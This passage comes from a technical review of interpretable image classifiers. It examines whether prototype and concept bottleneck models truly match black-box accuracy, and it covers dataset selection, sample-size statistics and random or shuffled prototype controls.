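On dogs, all eight models fall below the black box, by between 4.5 and 26.4 points. Testing TesNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net only on birds and cars would not reveal this gap, because all three appear to match the black box on those datasets.

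The table supports the suspicion that birds and cars are favourable choices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset. Carretero and colleagues used published results where they existed and ran the official code otherwise. ProtoPNet's 79.2% on birds, for instance, is the published figure for a ResNet-34, so part of that 5.0-point gap comes from the backbone. For pets, dogs and flowers, the prototype models may have run with settings their developers chose for birds. The overlap between Stanford Dogs and ImageNet could also favour whichever model changes its pretrained features least.

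Carretero and colleagues compared their model, OPAL, with matched baselines and didn't find these losses, so prototype heads don't have to lose accuracy on dogs and flowers. But a claim of parity for one of the older models needs evidence from more than bird and car datasets.

### Four datasets without a matched baseline

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on CUB, a car dataset and two datasets that prototype papers rarely use. All three had a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

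The researchers divided the NICO dataset's 12,980 photographs of ten kinds of animal by colour, so that the training and test photographs had different backgrounds. On AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the models had to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, instead of naming the animal.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
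| CUB | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 6.7 |
| Cars | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 3.2 |
| NICO | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% | 1.5 |
| AwA2 | 43.9% | 46.3% | 62.4% | 18.6 |

The paper has no matched baseline, so none of these figures can show whether parity holds. The interpretable model reached 90% accuracy on new backgrounds, but a plain ResNet-50 might have reached 88% or 97%.

The models also score 5–10% lower on birds and cars than originally reported. Schlinge and colleagues attribute most of this gap to shorter prototype vectors in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and to a coarser feature grid in PIP-Net. They tuned each model with 50 trials per dataset but didn't aim for the best possible accuracy.

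The differences between models depend heavily on the dataset. The three models perform almost identically on NICO but very differently on AwA2. NICO has only ten classes, and accuracies on it are around 90%, so it may be so easy that a mediocre head scores about as well as a good one.

The AwA2 accuracies are low partly because the scoring is strict. The models' F1 scores, which balance missed attributes against false ones, are between 92% and 94%, so an accuracy of 44% suggests that a photograph counts as correct only if the model gets all 49 attributes right. AwA2's attributes also describe kinds of animal rather than individual photographs, a weakness they share with CUB's majority-vote labels. A network could do well by recognising a zebra and predicting stripes because zebras have them.

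### ImageNet

ImageNet's standard task has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects. These classes don't share one set of parts. According to Tan and colleagues, none of the earlier prototype papers had tested their models on ImageNet.

Tan and colleagues ran the released code of four prototype models on a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet. The original network was 75.1% accurate. ProtoPNet reached 65.5%, a loss of 9.6 points, and Deformable ProtoPNet reached 63.4%, a loss of 11.7. TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card, even when processing one image at a time.

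These losses are much larger than those on birds. Against Tan and colleagues' own ResNet-34 baseline for CUB, ProtoPNet's published accuracy is 3.1 points lower and Deformable ProtoPNet's is 1.2 points lower. But the models' developers reported the bird results, while Tan and colleagues, a competing team, produced the ImageNet results. They describe changing only the number of classes and prototypes, so they probably kept the other settings used for birds. Even if better training raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.9 points, ProtoPNeXt's average gain over ProtoPNet on CUB, a loss of nearly 7 points would remain. That gain might not carry over, but these results make parity on ImageNet look unlikely for the older designs.

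Tan and colleagues' own model rewrites the trained head as an exact sum of prototypes, so it keeps the original network's accuracy on ImageNet too. For each class, the method first finds parts p₁ to p_k that recur in the features of the training images, then scales them to approximate the head's list of weights v. It finally spreads whatever is left over among the prototypes:

v = (α₁p₁ + r₁) + (α₂p₂ + r₂) + … + (α_k p_k + r_k)

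Here the α's are the scaling factors and the r's are shares of the remainder.

Without the remainder, accuracy on ImageNet was 16.4% with three prototypes per class and 28.4% with ten. The recurring parts therefore couldn't classify the images accurately by themselves, and the remainder restored the other 47 to 59 points. Tan and colleagues choose the shares so that each prototype's heat map changes as little as possible. On CUB, this usually improved the prototypes' consistency and stability scores. They give no such scores for ImageNet, which lacks the part labels needed for them. A harder dataset can't reveal a loss of accuracy in a model of this kind, so the model has to be tested on whether its adjusted prototypes still represent what their pictures show.

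Two papers from 2026 compare newer designs with plain backbones. Janusz and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 67.8% for InfoDisent, another prototype model, against about 80.8% for a plain ResNet-50. OPAL comes much closer to its baseline, with 76.1% against 76.7% for a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny.

OPAL's result is the best evidence here that a prototype head can work with 1,000 varied classes, though the baseline is again a problem. Both models started from torchvision's ImageNet weights, which torchvision lists at about 82.5% accuracy without further training. Carretero and colleagues' training recipe thus seems to have lowered the plain network's accuracy by almost 6 points on a task it had already learned. The hybrid scored 0.6 points below the retrained network, but more than 6 points below the original one. Some of that larger gap may be due to the recipe rather than the head, and training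 both models with a gentler recipe would show how much.

Carretero and colleagues also tested datasets of textures and scenes, where one might expect object parts to be less useful. OPAL beat its baseline by 2.8 points on textures and by 2.3 on scenes. Together with the small loss on ImageNet, these gains fit the idea that a constrained head helps most when training data are scarce. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so training on increasingly large samples of ImageNet would be a better test.

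### Breast masses

In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) compared ProtoPNet with a plain ResNet-18 on classifying breast masses in X-ray images as benign or malignant. ProtoPNet also had a ResNet-18 backbone, and both models started from ImageNet weights. The training set had 1,056 images and the test set had 262, with equal numbers of each class.

Carloni ran a separate random search for each model, trying 30 of 2,592 possible settings for ProtoPNet and 50 of 126 for the plain network. Carloni assessed each sampled setting by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training images into five parts and holds out each in turn. Images from one patient stayed in the same part.

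| | ProtoPNet | Plain ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy (standard deviation over folds) | 76.3% (3.4) | 77.6% (2.6) |
| Test accuracy | 68.5% | 65.4% |
| Malignant masses correctly identified in the test | 76.9% | 61.5% |

The plain network's accuracy was 1.3 points higher than ProtoPNet's in validation and 3.1 points lower in the test. Carloni describes ProtoPNet as improving classification performance, but the test difference is about eight images. If we treat the two test accuracies as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from an 11-point gain for ProtoPNet to a 5-point loss. The uncertainty may be greater, since several test images can come from the same patient.

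ProtoPNet found more of the malignant masses than the plain network, but it also raised more false alarms. It correctly classified 60% of the benign masses, compared with 69% for the plain network. Different decision thresholds could account for part of that difference, so a hospital would want to compare the models at the same false-alarm rate.

The baseline may also be weak. Carloni cites two other groups that reached 72.2% and 78.0% with a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, though they may have selected and split the images differently.

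This dataset did allow an expert review of the explanations, which most bird papers lack. A radiologist with 16 years of experience found the explanations convincing for 89% of the masses that ProtoPNet classified as malignant, but for only half of those it classified as benign. The sample had 30 images, so these percentages are rough.

### How many test photographs a parity test needs

To establish parity, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy to accept, and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and the largest acceptable loss the margin. A small or statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because a test with few photographs will usually miss a small loss.

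The most efficient design runs both models on the same photographs and compares them one photograph at a time. Let b be the share of photographs that only the black box gets right, and c the share that only the hybrid gets right. Photographs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Then, for n photographs,

head cost = b − c

standard error = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

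Suppose that b is 7% and c is 5% on CUB's 5,794 test photographs. The measured head cost is 2.0 points and its standard error is

√( (0.12 − 0.0004) / 5,794 ) ≈ 0.0045

or 0.45 points. The 95% confidence interval is 2.0 ± 0.9, so the true loss probably lies between 1.1 and 2.9 points. If b and c were both 6%, the measured cost would be zero and the interval would run from −0.9 to +0.9. That would rule out a loss of 2 points but not one of half a point.

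Most papers publish only the two accuracies, so a reader can't calculate b and c, the numbers of test photographs that only one of the two models classifies correctly. A reader who treats accuracies of 82% and 80% as independent gets an interval of 2.0 ± 1.4 percentage points for the difference. Publishing each model's prediction for every test photograph would take developers almost no work and would let readers use the narrower interval based on b and c.

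The same reasoning gives the size of test set a researcher needs. For a margin m, written as a fraction,

n ≈ 7.85 × (b + c) / m²

With that many photographs, a hybrid with no true loss has an 80% chance that its 95% interval will lie entirely below the margin. The last row of the table applies when a reader has to treat the accuracies as independent.

| Comparison | Photographs for a 2-point margin | Photographs for a 1-point margin |
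|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, one model right on 12% of them | 2,400 | 9,400 |
| Same photographs, one model right on 20% of them | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| Two separate accuracies near 80% | 6,300 | 25,100 |

CUB is therefore large enough to tell parity from a 2-point loss if researchers compare the models photograph by photograph, but it is too small for a 1-point margin. If the models disagree on 20% of 262 images, as might happen with the breast masses, the smallest workable margin is about 8 points.

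These intervals cover only the variation from the random choice of test photographs. Accuracy also varies between training runs. If each model's accuracy varies by 0.3 points between runs and the researcher averages three runs of each, the interval of ±0.9 points grows to about ±1.0. The intervals also don't cover the choice of species. Someone who wants to generalise to other birds should also resample whole species, since a model may do well on one group of birds and badly on another.

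### Picking the datasets

A useful dataset is hard enough for a loss of accuracy to be visible. The plain ConvNeXt-Tiny is 95.6% accurate on flowers, so a hybrid that loses 2 points makes about 45% more errors. On a dataset where the plain network is 75% accurate, the same loss would mean only 8% more errors. Papers that test on easy datasets should therefore report the change in errors as well as the change in accuracy.

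Researchers should include at least one dataset on which they have a specific reason to expect the head under test to lose accuracy. A prototype head might struggle with classes that differ in the number or arrangement of their parts, and a concept head might struggle with a task for which no complete list of concepts exists. NICO, with its changed backgrounds, would be a good addition if researchers trained a plain network alongside the hybrid. Matching accuracy on such data would be stronger evidence of parity than matching it on another set of bird photographs.

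Researchers should also try more than one backbone on each dataset. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) compares the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of ProtoPNet and a black box on three backbones. ProtoPNet scores 2.3 points higher on VGG-16 and 0.7 higher on ResNet-50, but 3.5 lower on DenseNet-161, the best backbone for both models. A paper that used only VGG-16 would have reported an accuracy gain from interpretability, even though the best black box beats the best ProtoPNet on the same data.

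If the claim concerns a particular use, the most important dataset is one from that use. A hospital deciding whether to replace its mammogram classifier learns little from results on bird photos, and it can collect test images from its own scanners. The developers should fix the datasets and the accuracy margin for parity before they see any results. They should also report every dataset they tried, since otherwise they could test on ten and publish only the three with the smallest accuracy losses.

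## Testing what a prototype head contributes

A hybrid can match a well-tuned black box on a demanding dataset even if its prototypes do nothing useful. Researchers can test whether the prototypes matter by changing them and measuring accuracy again. A bird classifier that works by comparing heads and wings with stored patches of heads and wings should become much less accurate when the stored patches come from photographs of cars.

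A fall in accuracy shows that the model relied on whatever the researchers changed. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the model didn't need what they changed or another part of the model compensated for its loss. Which explanation is more likely depends on how the researchers made the change.

### Classifying birds with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek ran this test on ProtoViT, a 2024 prototype network with a vision transformer backbone. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four patch vectors. The model finds the patches in a new photograph that best match these vectors and adds up the cosine similarities, so a perfect match scores 4. A linear layer then predicts the species from the scores, as in ProtoPNet.

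The researchers trained ProtoViT on cropped CUB photographs, using three small transformers pretrained on ImageNet. The replacement pictures came from 8,144 photographs of cars and 2,044 ImageNet photographs of 13 kinds of bird that the researchers did not find in CUB, including penguins, storks and vultures.

Baniecki and Biecek tried each collection in two ways. For the "random assignment" columns below, they replaced the CUB photographs with the new ones at the projection step during training. ProtoViT takes each prototype from photographs of its own class, so they assigned the new photographs to bird species at random, which gave each species about 40 car photographs or 10 photographs of unseen birds. For the "matched" columns, they started from a trained model, searched the whole collection for the patches most similar to each stored prototype, and replaced the prototype with the features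 of those patches. They then fine-tuned the model for ten more epochs. The table gives mean accuracy on CUB over five runs.

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Unseen birds, random assignment | Unseen birds, matched | Cars, random assignment | Cars, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

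With the CaiT backbone, randomly assigned car prototypes lower accuracy by 12.7 points, and matched ones by only 1.5, to 85.7%. ProtoViT's published accuracy with the same backbone and bird prototypes is 85.8%, so nobody could tell from the accuracy alone that the stored pictures showed cars. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest backbone, is harder to manipulate and loses 6.7 points even with matching.

Cars are on average 0.8 points worse than unseen birds after matching, compared with 7.9 points worse with random assignment. The 0.8 points may understate how much the change of subject matters, because the car collection is four times as large, which makes a close match easier to find.

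### What the car prototypes preserve

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is interpretable. This seems right, since the matched models recognise birds well while showing the user pictures of cars. But the search picked the car patches, from more than a million, for their closeness to the original vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the stored vectors are irrelevant. If a blue car door has nearly the same features as a blue wing, swapping them barely changes the calculation.

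Some of the published examples fit this explanation. One manipulated model recognises the lazuli bunting, which has blue plumage, mainly by its similarity to blue car parts, and another of the model's prototypes links orange patches on birds and cars. A prototype that detects blue could help classify birds even if the car picture is a misleading label for it. The experiment would then show that images can be similar in feature space without looking alike to a person, but not that the prototypes contribute nothing.

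Random assignment gives poorer matches and lowers accuracy on cars by 9.0 to 15.9 points, so the content of the vectors seems to matter. Models with random assignment still pick the right one of 200 species 69% to 77% of the time.

Fine-tuning also makes the matched results harder to interpret. Baniecki and Biecek report that accuracy falls as they replace a larger share of the prototypes, and that retraining the last layer can correct for the replacement. The models with original prototypes apparently did not get the ten extra epochs, which might have raised their accuracy too. Measuring accuracy straight after the swap shows how much the trained model depends on its own vectors, and measuring it again after retraining the last layer shows whether other vectors could have worked as well.

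### Why a linear layer can make up for the wrong prototypes

Elementary algebra, applied to the definition of distance, explains why retraining can be so effective. This derivation is not a published finding about any of these models.

Consider one location in the image, with features z, a list of d numbers. Let D_j be the squared distance from z to prototype p_j:

D_j = ‖z − p_j‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 p_j · z + ‖p_j‖²

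The term ‖z‖² is the same for every prototype, so it cancels when we subtract one squared distance from another:

D₀ − D_j = 2 (p_j − p₀) · z + ‖p₀‖² − ‖p_j‖²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Now take d + 1 prototypes in general position, which means that the d differences p_j − p₀ point in independent directions. Any list of weights w is then a combination of those differences:

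w = 2 β₁ (p₁ − p₀) + … + 2 β_d (p_d − p₀)

It follows that

w · z = β₁ (D₀ − D₁) + … + β_d (D₀ − D_d) + constant

A linear layer that receives the squared distances can therefore reproduce any linear classifier of z. Suppose d is 2 and the prototypes are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then the class score 3z₁ − z₂ equals D₀ − 1.5 D₁ + 0.5 D₂ + 1. With three other prototypes in general position, the layer could produce exactly the same score using different weights.

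This argument does not depend on what the prototypes show. It holds for patches of birds or cars, and also for random vectors, which are almost certain to be in general position. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes with at most 512 numbers each, which is far more prototypes than the argument requires. Cosine similarity makes the algebra simpler, because the similarity to each prototype is linear in the features once they are scaled to length 1.

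The result also holds for a whole photograph if the head averages the squared distances over all locations. The head can then reproduce any linear classifier of the averaged features, including the ordinary head of a ResNet.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

ProtoPNet uses a logarithm to convert squared distances into similarities before passing them to its last layer, which makes the scores depend heavily on whether a prototype is nearby. If ε is negligible, increasing a squared distance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the similarity by 0.61, while increasing it from 10 to 20 lowers it by less than 0.05. Because of the logarithm, ‖z‖² no longer cancels when we subtract one similarity from another. If the distances vary only slightly across photographs, the logarithm is nearly linear and the equivalence holds approximately. Over a wider range, the position of each prototype affects what the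 head can compute.

Max pooling breaks the equivalence in another way. Each prototype's score comes from the patch that matches it best, so one score may come from the bird's head and another from its feet. The difference between those scores combines features from two locations and can't be rewritten as a weighted sum of the averaged features. The prototype's content also determines which patch the model uses. ProtoViT's matching step has the same effect.

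The argument also requires a last layer that can give any prototype a positive or negative weight for any species. ProtoPNet's training pushes the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero. If a species' score depends only on its own ten prototypes, it can use at most ten directions in a feature space with 128 or more dimensions, so the choice of directions matters much more.

An older experiment suggests that these restrictions matter in practice. *But that's not why* (2022) identified an average of 206 of a ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes as showing something other than the bird. Removing such prototypes lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 73.2%, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 74.5%. The roughly 1,800 remaining prototypes would have been enough for a full recovery if the head had used averaged squared distances. The logarithm and max pooling may explain the remaining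 loss, but the retraining may also have been too short or too constrained.

Removing prototypes can reduce a model's accuracy even when other prototypes could replace them. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) removed 10 of a ProtoPNet's 21 prototypes, which substantially reduced accuracy. It then sampled 25 more prototypes from the same network and discarded the 10 unwanted ones, along with 9 of the new ones that focused mainly on the background. The remaining 27 gave the same test accuracy as the original 21. This shows that the trained network's features are redundant, but not that arbitrary vectors would work, since all the replacements came from that network.

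### Equal accuracy by construction

The method of Tan and colleagues rewrites a trained head as a sum of prototypes. It uses average pooling and no logarithm, so a similar equivalence holds exactly.

For each class, it begins by factorising the features of the training images. Tan and colleagues stack the features of all patches into a large table F, with one row per patch, and look for two smaller tables E and P whose product is close to F:

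minimise ‖F − EP‖², with no negative entries in E or P

The k rows of P are the initial prototypes, and E records how strongly each one occurs in each patch. Because no entry is negative, the prototypes cannot cancel one another, which tends to separate an object into parts. With three prototypes per bird species, the method typically finds the head, belly and wing.

The scaling factors come from a least-squares fit to v, the head's list of weights for the class:

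minimise ‖v − (α₁p₁ + … + α_k p_k)‖²

For ResNet-34, v contains 512 numbers. With three prototypes, the method has only three scaling factors to adjust, so the approximation is usually poor. The residual is the part of v that the approximation leaves out, R = v − (α₁p₁ + … + α_k p_k).

Tan and colleagues divide R among the prototypes by making the heat map of each share r_i resemble that of p_i over the training images, after normalising both. The last share is R minus all the others, so the shares sum exactly to R. Dividing R in proportion to the scaling factors would be simplest, but they found that this gave much less consistent and stable prototypes.

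The initial and final prototypes were tested on ImageNet with ResNet-34, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CoC-Tiny, a small network that treats an image as a set of points.

| Network | 3 initial prototypes per class | 5 initial prototypes | 10 initial prototypes | Any of these numbers, after adding the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 16.4% | 20.4% | 28.4% | 75.1% |
| ViT-Base | 50.8% | 52.1% | 54.8% | 76.3% |
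| CoC-Tiny | 45.1% | 49.3% | 54.3% | 71.9% |

The last column has to equal the accuracy of the original classifier. If x is the table of an image's patch features, the class score before and after the split is

average(x · v) = average(x · (α₁p₁ + r₁)) + … + average(x · (α_k p_k + r_k))

The same would be true of any vectors that add up to v. A developer could draw two random vectors, set the third to v minus their sum, and report three "prototypes" per class with 75.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Parity is therefore no evidence about the quality of such a model's prototypes.

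For the transformer, parity also depends on which black box the prototype model is compared with. The 76.3% comes from a head that averages the patch features. The same network reaches 80.7% when it classifies from its classification token, a separate vector that transformers often use for classification. The prototype model is 4.4 points less accurate than that version.

### What the residual does to readability

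Because the model needs the residual to be accurate, a user needs to know what the residual responds to.

The scaling step uses a least-squares fit, which leaves a residual R perpendicular to every initial prototype, so R · p_i = 0 for each one. R as a whole therefore contributes nothing for a patch whose features exactly equal an initial prototype. It responds only to aspects of the features that the initial prototypes don't capture, and with ResNet-34 those aspects account for most of the accuracy. The word "head" beside a final prototype would describe the evidence well only if it also covered the residual's share.

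The heat-map constraint partly addresses this problem by encouraging each share to act where its prototype acts. But, as with consistency scores, two vectors can highlight the same head for different reasons. The constraint is also hard to satisfy. With three prototypes, the search must set 1,024 numbers for each ResNet-34 class, and Tan and colleagues stop it after at most 100 iterations. The search usually moves only one of its trial points per iteration, so the shares may end close to where they started.

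Tan and colleagues found that consistency and stability improved on CUB with five or ten prototypes per species. This improvement is better evidence for the method than its accuracy, because these two scores could have fallen.

Average pooling also has an advantage over max pooling. The heat maps of Tan and colleagues' prototypes add up exactly to the class score, whereas ProtoPNet's heat map can highlight patches that contributed nothing, because max pooling counts only the most similar patch. Tan and colleagues also show how a user might correct a prediction. Their network misclassified an oboe, and one of the prototypes involved appeared to respond to long, thin pipes. Setting that prototype's contribution to zero corrected the prediction. But this is only one example, and removing part of a wrong class's score could correct the prediction even if the user had misunderstood the prototype.

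### Prototypes that did not come from images

Each prototype vector in OPAL is a list of zeros with a single 1, fixed before training, so it contains no information about images. Carretero and colleagues prove that, under their requirements, any other choice would only reorder the channels, which the learned layer before the prototypes can compensate for. OPAL's accuracy and any meaning its prototypes have therefore come from the backbone and that learned layer.

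Carretero and colleagues also measured whether a class's five prototypes fall on different parts of the image. Without the competition between channels, all five often fell on the same cell of the feature grid. On pets and dogs, they occupied an average of about 1.3 different cells, compared with nearly 5 in the full model. Accuracy on these two datasets was slightly higher without competition, at 93.2% against 92.8% on pets and 87.2% against 86.9% on dogs. On the other three datasets, removing the competition lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether the prototypes give the user five separate pieces of evidence.

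Another way to test the role of the pictures is to leave out prototype projection. *ProtoSolo* (2025), which introduced a network that classifies with a single activated prototype, reports higher accuracy without projection. This is evidence that prototypes don't have to match training patches exactly for the network to be accurate. It isn't evidence that any vector would work, because the prototypes still stayed close to image features.

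Some models barely use their prototypes to predict. *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a model for lung scans in which separate layers predict clinical attributes. A variant that instead took the attribute scores from a prototype was less accurate for some attributes. According to the paper, the prototypes mainly add explanations based on example cases. These explanations may be useful to a doctor, but the model's accuracy is not evidence that classification by prototypes works.

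### Random and shuffled prototypes

*What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (Tao, Won and Choi, 2026) has the most thorough recent controls, though its prototypes are not image patches. The system recognises objects from photographs. For each object, it stores 45 numbers that describe the object's shape, taken from a 3D scan. A small trained network converts frozen image features into another 45 numbers, and the system picks the object whose stored numbers are most similar to these.

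Tao and colleagues replaced the real shape descriptions with descriptions of randomly generated shapes. In a separate test, they shuffled the real descriptions among the objects. They retrained the small network for each test. The table shows the accuracy of this part of the system with DINOv2 features, and that of logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on the same features and labels.

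| Dataset | Real shapes | Random shapes | Shuffled shapes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-LESS, 28 industrial parts | 56.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| HOPE, 28 household objects | 45.9% | 42.9% | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| The researchers' own 18 industrial parts | 90.4% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

Tao and colleagues detected an advantage for real shapes only on the household objects, where real shapes scored 2.8 points higher than shuffled ones (95% interval 0.8 to 4.7). With features from MetaCLIP, another pretrained backbone, the advantage disappeared, and random shapes scored 2.2 points higher than real ones. The full system, which also compares each photograph with an average image of every object, was never more than about one point more accurate with real shapes than with either control.

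The controls suggest that most of the system's accuracy came from the labelled images used to train the small network, which can learn to map each object to almost any distinct set of 45 numbers. Tao and colleagues trace this idea to Hoffer and colleagues, who found in 2018 that networks can keep their accuracy with a fixed, random output layer if the preceding layers are trained. A developer who tested only the real shapes could easily have credited them with the system's accuracy.

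Shuffling can also reveal a strong dependence. Tao and colleagues' system compares new photographs directly with average images, with no trainable layer that could adapt if those images were shuffled. When they shuffled the images, accuracy on the industrial parts in T-LESS fell from 56.0% to 1.3%, below the 3.6% expected by chance.

The content of prototypes can affect accuracy even when the whole network is trained. Tao and colleagues retrained an earlier model, Hyperspherical Prototype Networks, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 everyday classes. Each class has a fixed prototype of ten numbers, and the prototypes are arranged to reflect the meanings of the classes. Accuracy was 57.1% with the original arrangement and averaged 50.0% with shuffled versions, a difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 6.4 to 7.8).

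The number of dimensions may explain why this result differs from OPAL's. A hundred prototypes can't all be perpendicular in ten dimensions, so some classes have closer neighbours than others, and placing similar classes near each other probably helps. OPAL's class anchors are all perpendicular, so training could compensate for shuffling them.

Zhu and colleagues tested prototypes on frozen DINO features. When they removed the constraints that help their clustering method group similar patches, the prototypes could not classify images. With the constraints, the prototypes could recognise objects even before the feature space was tuned, and tuning it greatly improved accuracy. Poor prototypes can therefore make a model fail when nothing else adapts to them.

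### Controls for a patch-based model

None of these experiments replaces the prototypes in a trained ProtoPNet or ProtoViT with random vectors and then retrains only the last layer. That test would take little compute, because developers could freeze the backbone and compute each photograph's features once. To make the results comparable, they would need to retrain every version by the same amount, including the one with the original prototypes.

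| Version | What the comparison with the original tests |
|---|---|
| Closest patches from unrelated images | Whether accuracy depends on the pictures showing the right kind of object |
| Training patches chosen at random | Whether learning the prototypes was useful |
| Random vectors with the same average and spread as the originals | Whether the prototypes need to resemble image features at all |
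| Original prototypes shuffled between classes | Whether each prototype has to belong to its own class |
| Linear probe on the same features | Whether the head adds anything to what the backbone already provides |

Developers should measure the four prototype versions before and after retraining, repeat the random choices several times, and retrain under the original model's restrictions. If the original allows each species to use only its own prototypes, a control with unrestricted weights could recover accuracy by bypassing the structure that makes the head readable.

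If the model is as accurate with random vectors as with the original prototypes after this retraining, the accuracy comes from the backbone and the last layer, and the developers shouldn't credit it to comparisons with stored cases. If accuracy falls sharply, the learned vectors matter, though the pictures used to illustrate them may still be misleading.

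## Testing what a concept head contributes

A prototype network can keep most of its accuracy when pictures of cars replace its stored pictures of birds. The equivalent test for a concept bottleneck model replaces the names of its concepts with random words. If accuracy holds, the model didn't need concepts that describe the images. Another test keeps the names but replaces each graded score with a yes or no. Any accuracy lost depended on the exact values of the scores, which may carry information that the names don't cover.

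### Accuracy under three kinds of training

Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models reached accuracy parity on knee X-rays but not on birds. The table gives the error for each kind of training. The backbone is Inception-v3 for birds and ResNet-18 for knee X-rays. The X-ray models grade arthritis from 0 to 3, and their errors are root mean square errors in grade points.

| Model | Error on bird species | Error on knee X-rays |
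|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Black box | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Black box with concepts as a side task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

Only the independent model learned to classify from the true concepts rather than from predicted scores. Joint training minimises

class loss + λ × sum of concept losses

A jointly trained concept bottleneck model is an ordinary black box when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is close to zero, and it behaves like a sequentially trained model when λ is very large. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for grading knee X-rays and λ = 0.01 for identifying birds.

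Parity on knee grading is unsurprising because radiologists assign the grade using the same ten signs, so a bottleneck that keeps only those signs discards little relevant information. On birds, the joint model's error rate is 4.1 percentage points lower than the independent model's. Its attribute scores are slightly more accurate (an average error of 3.1% against 3.4%), but they may also carry extra information about the species.

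One variant fits the second explanation. The joint model normally passes raw scores, which can be any number, to its last layer. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that probabilities make training harder. Probabilities near 0 or 1 also leave less room for extra information, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

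Correcting the concepts is a more direct test of whether the head uses them. On the knee data, replacing two predicted signs with the true ones cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted signs with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the last layer had learned to use something other than the ten signs.

Koh and colleagues also gave each bird species its own type of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds in the test. The black box got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Concept training made the model rely less on the background. The comparison doesn't include a black box trained with concepts as a side task, which might have improved too.

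### Concepts written by a language model

Few datasets have concept labels, so later developers used CLIP instead of human annotators. CLIP's image and text encoders give similar vectors to matching pictures and phrases. The developer asks a language model for visual features that distinguish each class, such as "white throat patch", and encodes each phrase with CLIP. Each concept's score is the cosine similarity between its phrase's vector and the image's vector. A linear layer then predicts the class from all the scores.

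LaBo, a model of this kind from 2023, uses 50 phrases per class by default, or 10,000 for CUB. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced label-free concept bottleneck models the same year. These also take their concepts from a language model and need no human concept labels.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, compared several such models with a linear probe on the same CLIP backbone (ViT-L/14). Over 11 datasets, the probe averaged 87.4%, LaBo 85.7% (1.7 points lower) and their own model, PCBM-ReD, 87.0% (0.4 points lower). On CUB, the probe reached 84.5%, LaBo 81.9% and PCBM-ReD 84.8%. These figures don't show whether the concept phrases matter.

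### Random words in place of concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested this by replacing phrases from the language model GPT-3 with nonsense phrases, each made of one to five random English words. They used a smaller CLIP backbone (ViT-B/32), whose image vectors have 512 numbers. The table gives accuracy with 4 phrases and with 512.

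| Dataset | 4 random | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 random | 512 from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Flowers | 3.3% | 28.9% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Food | 7.8% | 16.2% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| Pets | 14.3% | 28.1% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| Cars | 5.1% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.8% | 8.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

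(For flowers, food and pets, the last two columns use as many phrases as GPT-3 supplied for that dataset.)

With 4 phrases, GPT-3 phrases are on average 13.3 points more accurate than random phrases. With 512, the advantage shrinks to 0.9 points. Yan and colleagues describe the two as equally accurate on CUB at 512, although a gap of 2.9 points remains, the largest in the table for that number of phrases. They also report that accuracy on CUB falls only slightly with 256 random phrases but drops dramatically with 64.

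Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in *Waffling around for Performance*, using CLIP without training a classifier. They added either GPT-3 descriptions or random words and characters to each class name. Accuracy over eight datasets averaged 58.56% with the descriptions and 58.57% with the random text, against 57.34% for CLIP's usual prompt. Every prompt still contained the class name, so this doesn't test a bottleneck. Their explanation is that averaging over many versions of a prompt gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means.

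### Why enough words can stand in for any concepts

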